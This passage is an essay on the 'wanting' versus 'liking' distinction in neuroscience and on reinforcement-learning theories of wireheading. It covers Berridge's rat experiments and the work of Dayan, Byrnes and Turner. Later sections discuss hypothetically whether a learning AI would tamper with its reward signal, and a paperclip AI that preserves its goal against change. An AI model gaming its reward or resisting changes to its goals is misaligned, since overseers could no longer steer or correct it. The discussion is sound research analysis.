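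Alexander also used the example of people who say they care about the environment but pollute it. One commenter objected that a single person's pollution makes almost no difference, so someone can pollute and still sincerely want a rule that would stop everyone.

Even if choices are poor evidence of what people enjoy, enjoyment may not be all that is good for them. One commenter, who had read a lot of happiness research, thought the happiest life would have long walks, meditation and charity, and fewer stressful goals such as demanding careers and parenthood. The commenter didn't want that life and would rather get what they wanted than what would make them happy. Alexander did not choose between wanting and liking. He thought a government or AI that served only wanting would give people shiny things they didn't enjoy, while one that served only liking would come close to wireheading them.

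### Two meanings of "utility"

Alexander had also argued that the neuroscience posed a problem for utilitarianism. He wrote that if you choose X over Y, then X by definition has higher utility for you. Utility therefore represents wanting, and a utilitarian who maximizes it might not produce happiness.

A commenter called Benthamite replied that Alexander was using "utility" in two senses. In decision theory, if a person's preferences are consistent in certain ways, a function *u* can represent them, with *u*(X) greater than *u*(Y) exactly when the person prefers X to Y. The function does not measure pleasure. Ethicists discussing utilitarianism use "utility" to mean pleasure or good. The discovery that people choose things they do not enjoy is a problem only for someone who thinks the decision theorist's function measures the pleasure that a hedonistic utilitarian wants to maximize.

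Alexander accepted the criticism and said he had been equivocating. He added that utilitarianism becomes much harder if preferences cannot determine what is ethically good. Preference utilitarians, who think the good consists in satisfying people's preferences, have to decide whether a craving counts when the person who has it would be glad to be rid of it.

### Muehlhauser's argument about AI

In June 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, another LessWrong writer, applied the research to AI in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*. Some people had told him that all human action aims at pleasure, or that a superintelligent machine would be safe if its programmers told it to maximize pleasure. He answered them with a thought experiment, followed by some neuroscience.

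The thought experiment was a variation on the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine. Scientists offer to connect you to a machine that will give you maximal pleasure for the rest of a very long life. They will then launch you into deep space, where nobody can interfere. According to Muehlhauser, most people refuse because they want things besides pleasure, such as visiting Costa Rica or helping their loved ones succeed.

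Because people can be wrong about their own desires, Muehlhauser then turned to the evidence that dopamine changes "wanting" without changing "liking". He also cited a 2009 experiment by Tindell and colleagues on rats that had always found intensely salty solutions unpleasant. The first time the rats were short of salt, their brain activity showed signs of "wanting" it. Muehlhauser concluded that people desire more than pleasure, so an AI that maximized pleasure would not give them what they want.

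But the neuroscience and the thought experiment concern different kinds of desire. A craving for a drug that no longer gives pleasure shows that pleasure is not the only thing that motivates people, but few people would want an AI to promote such cravings. The desire to see loved ones succeed is a much better reason not to build a pleasure-maximizing AI. The evidence that people want this for its own sake comes from the thought experiment, and the rat experiments add little.

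Commenters also pointed out problems with the thought experiment. People might refuse because they fear isolation in space, or because they prefer the life they already have. One commenter cited a study in which a slight majority of people said they would stay in a simulation if they were already in one.

Other commenters argued that a desire's cause does not tell us what the desire is for. Rats may "want" salt before they have ever enjoyed it, but once people know that something is pleasant, they may want it for the pleasure. ArisKatsaris, who defended Muehlhauser, would choose an average life after which humanity survives, rather than a hundred years of perfect pleasure followed by human extinction. An opponent replied that the thought of humanity surviving is itself pleasant, and ArisKatsaris answered that it is pleasant because people already value survival.

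To test this, ArisKatsaris added an offer to rewire your brain so that you would enjoy the end of humanity. Someone who cared only about their own pleasure should find the offer attractive, but ArisKatsaris would refuse it. The opponent would refuse too, but only because rewiring could have unpredictable effects. A guarantee against side effects should remove that objection, yet many people would still refuse, which suggests that they care about humanity and not just about how they feel.

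Another commenter thought that Muehlhauser's machine was incomplete, and that a proper one would stimulate "wanting" as well as "liking", and perhaps learning. This would deal with Alexander's worry, since the wirehead would enjoy what they craved. But the machine would not satisfy someone who wants a sick friend to recover, because the friend would still be ill. Dopamine may help produce that desire, but the desire is about the friend.

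Muehlhauser's argument could also lead people to repeat the original mistake. A commenter predicted that they would propose an AI that maximized the brain activity associated with wanting. Such an AI might fill the world with people who crave things but enjoy none of them. Muehlhauser agreed and joked that he would write a separate post about that proposal.

### The hedonist reply

A hedonist can accept all of Berridge's findings, and agree that people desire things other than pleasure, while still holding that only pleasure is good in itself. On this view, desire without pleasure is a defect in human motivation. One commenter asked why anyone should want something that doesn't make them happy just because their genes make them value it. Another argued that people can be mistaken in what they want, as when a child wants to touch a fire, but not in what they like.

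A hedonist would say that the electrode in Alexander's unhappy wirehead is in the wrong place. If stimulation causes craving without pleasure, surgeons should instead stimulate the sites that produce "liking". Alexander had anticipated this response when he wrote that maximizing liking would differ from wireheading only in where the probe goes.

The hedonic hotspots are the obvious candidates. Berridge and Kringelbach report that rats come to prefer the place where they received an opioid injection in the accumbens hotspot. This suggests the drug is rewarding even without sugar, although going back to a place is also a sign of "wanting".

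*Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism* (Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger, 2018) found that an opioid blocker reduced people's pleasure in erotic pictures more than in symbols of reward such as money. The blocker also reduced activity in reward-related brain areas when the reward arrived, but not while people were anticipating it. This links opioids to enjoyment in particular. But it does not show that stimulating the opioid system would produce bliss, because a signal can be necessary for pleasure without being enough to cause it.

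Moving the electrode might not be enough either. B-19's electrode was already in or near the accumbens, which contains a hotspot. An electrode excites many kinds of neuron around its tip, whereas the hotspot experiments used drugs that act on particular receptors. Berridge told the University of Michigan that the brain has to activate several opioid sites together to make someone like something more. Repeated stimulation might also weaken the pleasure. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that this can happen with drugs, as opioid systems become less responsive while "wanting" grows.

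Pleasurable wireheading may still be possible despite these problems. One of Alexander's commenters expected that in fifty years, brain technology could produce love, fulfilment and tranquillity. Alexander's argument would not apply to a wirehead who really felt these things.

A person might still refuse to wirehead, and one of Muehlhauser's commenters compared such a person to an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI could rewrite its goal so that it always counted as achieved, but it would judge this change by its current goal and reject it, predicting that fewer paperclips would result. Similarly, someone who cares about their family has a reason to refuse a machine that would make them happy while their family suffered. A hedonist can reply that this explains the refusal without justifying it, since paperclips are not valuable just because an AI wants them, and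 the same may be true of what people want.

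## Reinforcement learning accounts of the distinction, 2011 to 2026

If an urge is enough to make an animal act, pleasure seems to have no function. In 2010 a commenter called cousin_it raised this problem under Alexander's post on wireheads, asking why anyone would build a mind with two forms of motivation.

Alexander replied in *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited* (2011) that liking is the feeling of positive reinforcement and wanting is the feeling of motivation. Reinforcement makes people repeat what they did, so they usually come to want what they like. But wanting doesn't always match liking. Someone who has enjoyed popcorn at the cinema may crave it there but never think of it at a used-car dealership. A gambler who wins occasionally may keep playing while hating most of it. A reader may stick with a joke book even though they would enjoy a novel more, because the novel's first few pages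 take effort.

Alexander warned that formal research instead treated "wanting" and "liking" as separate systems. The amphetamine experiment shows why: the drug increased rats' "wanting" for sugar without increasing their "liking". If wanting came only from past liking, the rats should have liked the sugar more before they wanted it more. Alexander's examples show how one learning process can lead people to want and like different things, but they draw on Berridge's terms more than on his evidence.

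### "Liking" as an early estimate

Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist in Tübingen, proposes in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (2022) that "liking" is a quick estimate of what something will be worth in the long run, and that the brain can later cancel this estimate.

A food's long-run value is its nutrition. The gut takes time to measure this, and the animal does many other things in the meantime, so it is hard to learn which action obtained the nutrition. Taste provides an immediate guess at the food's nutritional value.

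Dayan builds the idea into temporal difference learning, a standard method in which the learner compares successive predictions. At each moment it computes a prediction error:

δ = *r* + *V*(next) − *V*(now)

Here *r* is the reward at this moment, and *V* is the value function's prediction of future reward. If δ is positive, things are going better than the learner predicted, and the learner raises *V*(now) by a fraction of δ. The activity of some dopamine neurons matches δ closely. When a reward comes late, it may take many repetitions for the earlier moments to gain any value.

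Dayan adds a function φ, which represents the guess:

δ = *r* + [φ(next) − φ(now)] + *V*(next) − *V*(now)

A sweet taste raises φ, so the learner gets a positive error at once. When the signal from the gut arrives, φ drops back by the same amount, and the real reward may or may not make up for the drop. Because the rise and fall cancel out, a bad guess can slow learning but cannot distort the learner's final values. Dayan compares "liking" to a loan that the processes behind "wanting" have to repay.

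In a simulation, Dayan gave a learner three flavours. The first was very sweet but had no nutritional value (φ = 2, *r* = 0). Its value rose quickly, then fell to zero. The second was nutritious but not sweet (φ = 0, *r* = 2), and its value rose slowly but ended up highest. The third was moderately sweet and moderately nutritious (φ = 1, *r* = 1), and its value rose quickly and stayed up. Dayan knew of no experiment that had tested this on animals.

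On this account, pleasure lets an animal learn sooner, and an electrode that produces only "liking" should eventually lose its appeal, as a sweet flavour does when no nutrition follows it.

Dayan's proposal starts from Berridge's finding that dopamine drives "wanting" but not the facial reactions to taste. Its simulations are not fitted to Berridge's data, and Dayan points out several difficulties. The guess should last until the gut has finished with the food, but animals that eat nutritious and empty pellets less than two minutes apart can easily confuse their effects. Learning that a flavour is nourishing also changes "liking" much less than "wanting", although researchers had expected animals to "like" the flavour more.

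### The salt-cue experiment

Dayan's learner has to discover by experience what a food is worth. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”* (2013), by Berridge and Mike Robinson (not the Terry Robinson of the earlier studies), reports an experiment in which rats seemed to know this without any such experience.

Twelve rats learned what each of three metal levers signalled when it came out of the wall with a sound. One signalled a squirt of 9 per cent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, through a tube into the mouth. Another, on the opposite wall, signalled sugar solution, and the third signalled nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

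One night the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day the experimenters presented the levers without any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it and began sniffing and nibbling it within seconds. They pressed it down over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. They were as attracted to the sugar lever as before and still showed almost no interest in the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active.

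"Liking" changed as well. Over 80 per cent of the rats made positive facial reactions to the salt lever itself. When the experimenters later gave them the salt solution, positive reactions were 40 times as frequent as on any previous day. The experiment therefore separates "wanting" from the value the rats had learned to attach to the cue, but not from "liking".

A cached value is a stored prediction that changes only when the learner experiences an outcome better or worse than expected. Something disgusting had followed the salt lever every time it appeared, so the lever's cached value should have been strongly negative. The rats had not tasted the salt again before the test, so nothing had raised that value. A learner that relied on cached values would have avoided the lever until it tasted the salt while in its new state and found it good.

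Planning would not have helped if the rats had relied on how good they remembered the outcome being, because they remembered it as bad too. Mike Robinson and Berridge argue that the lever reminded the rats of the sensation of saltiness, and that their brains recalculated its value to a body short of salt.

### Adding the body's needs to the reward

Berridge had already helped to develop a model of such changes. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, begin with the usual formula, in which the value of a cue is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. They then let the state of the body change the reward term:

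"wanting" = *f*(*r*, κ) + γ*V*(next)

The number γ discounts future rewards, and κ represents the relevant bodily state. When the body is in the same state as during learning, κ is 1 and the formula gives the ordinary learned value. Appetite raises κ above 1, and satiety lowers it below 1.

The function *f* has two versions. The first multiplies the reward by κ, which works when hunger makes a good food more attractive, but it cannot turn a negative value positive. In the model's simulations, an unpleasant salt solution has a learned value of −1.3. Multiplying this by a κ of 5 gives −6.5, so the rat should avoid the cue even more. The second version adds the natural logarithm of κ, which is about 1.6 when κ is 5. This raises the value from −1.3 to +0.3, so the cue becomes attractive.

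A negative κ would also turn a bad taste into a good one, but it would reverse the order of a set of tastes. The worst of three salt solutions would become the best, and the mildest the least attractive. Zhang and colleagues consider this reversal unrealistic. Adding a constant keeps the order intact.

The model shows what kind of calculation could produce the rats' behaviour, but the modeller has to choose the size of κ and whether to multiply or add. The model also assumes that a salt deficiency acts on cues for salt and not on cues for sugar, without explaining how the brain matches the deficiency to the right cues.

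A second experiment in the 2009 paper supports the model's separation of "wanting" from prediction. Rats learned that one cue came before a second cue, which came before sugar. The first cue predicted the sugar earliest, the second was the most "wanted" because it came closest to the sugar, and the sugar itself gave the pleasure. Amphetamine, and lasting sensitization from earlier doses, shifted the firing of neurons in the ventral pallidum towards the second cue, as a boost to "wanting" should. A boost to learned predictions would have shifted it towards the first cue, and a boost to pleasure towards the sugar.

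Dopamine's role in the salt result is less certain. In a separate group of rats, the salt lever and the deficiency together strongly activated the nucleus accumbens and the midbrain area that supplies its dopamine. However, *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens changed how much water rats drank but not their appetite for salt.

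### Why thirsty rats did not press for sugar water

Steven Byrnes, who studies motivation in the brain for its relevance to AI safety, first tried to explain the salt result in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020). He proposed that an innate circuit rewards a rat for thinking about salt when its body needs salt. He later withdrew the post, writing that it had "some kernels of truth but also lots of mistakes and confusions", and replaced it with *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024).

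The new post also had to explain a result that seems to contradict the salt experiment. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, as if they did not know that sugar water would quench their thirst. Rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty strongly preferred the lever.

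Byrnes explains both results by dividing the brain into two parts. A learning part, which includes the cortex and striatum, predicts both how well things are going in general and particular bodily events, such as an imminent salty taste. A largely innate part, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, receives these predictions and also monitors the body. When it receives a prediction of salt and the body lacks salt, it makes the rat's current thought attractive. The rat doesn't need to relearn anything, because the prediction of salt is the same as before and only the response to it has changed.

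Byrnes suggests that in the thirsty rats, the prediction of drinking never reached the innate part. The salt lever stayed out until the salt arrived, but the thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap before they could drink. He thinks predictions of bodily events fade quickly over such delays.

Mike Robinson and Berridge instead attribute the difference to distinctive cues. They think such a cue can itself become attractive, whereas choosing an action depends on remembering how good its outcome was. An observation by Balleine favours Byrnes's interpretation. Rats that had learned to press for food while hungry still pressed when they were full, but did not open the flap to get the food. Opening the flap is also an action, yet it changed with the rats' current state without any new experience. The smell of food behind the flap might explain this, but a later study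 that examined immediate and distant outcomes more systematically found the same general pattern.

Byrnes is unsure of his explanation even for the salt rats. They may at times have been slightly short of salt and eaten slightly salty food, and so could have learned a mild form of the rule and extended it. In January 2026 he added that he had oversimplified how quickly bodily predictions fade, at least in people, who can feel nauseated just thinking about a food that once made them sick.

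### Valence as a weighted average

Byrnes has also proposed how pleasure and motivation combine. He uses "valence" for the signal that determines whether a thought leads to action, and "hedonic tone" for the signal that people experience as pleasure or displeasure. In his account, valence is a weighted average of hedonic tone and a learned guess about how good the thought is.

Suppose you are sitting in a cold room and think of going upstairs for a sweater. Going upstairs is unpleasant, so the hedonic tone is −2. Experience has taught you that fetching a sweater is a good idea, so the learned value is +5. If tone has a weight of 0.3 and learned value has the remaining 0.7, the valence is:

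0.3 × (−2) + 0.7 × 5 = −0.6 + 3.5 = +2.9

The result is positive, so you get up even though you don't enjoy it. The weights can change with the situation. Hedonic tone mostly guides someone who has just felt water on a dry tongue, while someone working on a mathematical problem relies mostly on learned value.

Byrnes gives the cold room as an example of "wanting" without "liking". But you go upstairs because you expect to be warmer, which is an ordinary conscious desire, whereas Berridge's "wanting" can pull people towards things they do not expect to enjoy. The weighted average could also describe Berridge's cases if the learned value were too high, but Byrnes did not derive it from Berridge's measurements. He thought there was about a 30 per cent chance that he would come to see this account as importantly wrong.

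### What a learning machine comes to want

In Byrnes's model, hedonic tone also trains the learned value. If a massage feels good, thoughts about massages gain value and later become motivating. The person comes to want massages, but does not necessarily want the brain signal that did the training.

Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), distinguishes two drives that an AI that learns from a reward signal could develop. An AI with a weak wireheading drive wants more reward, other things being equal, while one with a strong wireheading drive cares about nothing else. He thinks almost all people have at most the weak drive, since they want to feel good but also care about other things.

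He gives several reasons why an AI might not come to want its reward signal. Learning may give most of the credit to whatever came just before the reward, and the signal comes too late. Earlier desires also have an advantage. A child learns that eating candy predicts reward, and years later learns that certain brain signals predict it equally well. By then candy already predicts the reward, so there is no prediction error left to make the brain signals desirable. Learning may also favour simple sensory features, such as a sweet taste, over abstract ideas about the brain.

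This argument relies on how learning algorithms assign credit and would hold without Berridge's experiments. A proposal in the same post is more closely related to them. Byrnes suggests that an AI could predict the consequences of a plan separately and pass the predictions to a simple function that its supervisors can adjust, much as a salt deficiency changes how much a rat values a prediction of salt. The supervisors could then change the AI's motivation immediately. Byrnes had no detailed plan for building such a system.

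Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, makes a broader case in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to pick up the rubbish. Later the robot works out that it could press the button itself, but that doing so would train it to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish. Its training has made it care about clearing rubbish, so it rejects the change for the same reason as the imagined paperclip AI.

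Turner concludes that wireheading is not the default result of reinforcement learning. He acknowledges that a robot that happened to press the button early in training might learn to keep pressing it, and he recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can understand the consequences. His argument does not depend on the difference between "wanting" and "liking". In a footnote, he says he does not know how pleasure relates to reward prediction error in the brain.

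In 2023 Turner added that the post was about model-free policy gradient methods, which directly strengthen actions that led to reward and do not plan with a model of the world. Critics reply that planning systems can pursue reward itself. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, searches possible moves for those most likely to win, and its reward measures winning.

The critics add that model-free training can produce a network that adapts to reward on its own. Suppose a network with a memory of past rewards has to choose between two levers. Only one gives a reward, and which one does changes from time to time. With enough training, the network can learn to switch levers after a few failures, even once its programmers have stopped training it. It is then tracking the reward rather than just repeating a habit. This makes Turner's conclusion less general, but it does not show that the network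 would tamper with the rewards if it could.

Even a planner may not aim at the reward signal. *Reward Function Design* points out that a system making complex plans generally judges them by its learned value function, because it cannot check each imagined plan against the real reward. The two agree in familiar situations but can differ in new ones. Whether such a system would wirehead therefore depends on how its learned value function rates taking control of the reward.

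Paul de Font-Reaulx of the University of Michigan argues that a rational learner would not want to wirehead. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward signal both updates the learner's values and is what the learner tries to maximize. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) separates these roles. On his account, the signal is evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the learner is actually trying to obtain. He compares this to vision, in which the brain uses a pattern of light on the retina to judge how far away an object is, but represents the distance rather than the pattern.

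On this view, manufactured reward is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion that a viewer can discount after learning how it works. A learner that wireheaded would be deceiving itself about its own goal. The view allows for some inaccurate reward signals, because temporal difference learning can still find the right values if the signal is correct on average. It fails if the signal is consistently misleading, as when sugar is rewarded as if it were healthy food.

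Berridge's experiments, which De Font-Reaulx does not draw on, suggest a problem for the comparison with illusions. Two equal lines can still look unequal after you measure them, and "wanting" can likewise outlast an addicted person's decision to abstain. A learner could correctly judge that manufactured reward was worthless and still "want" it.
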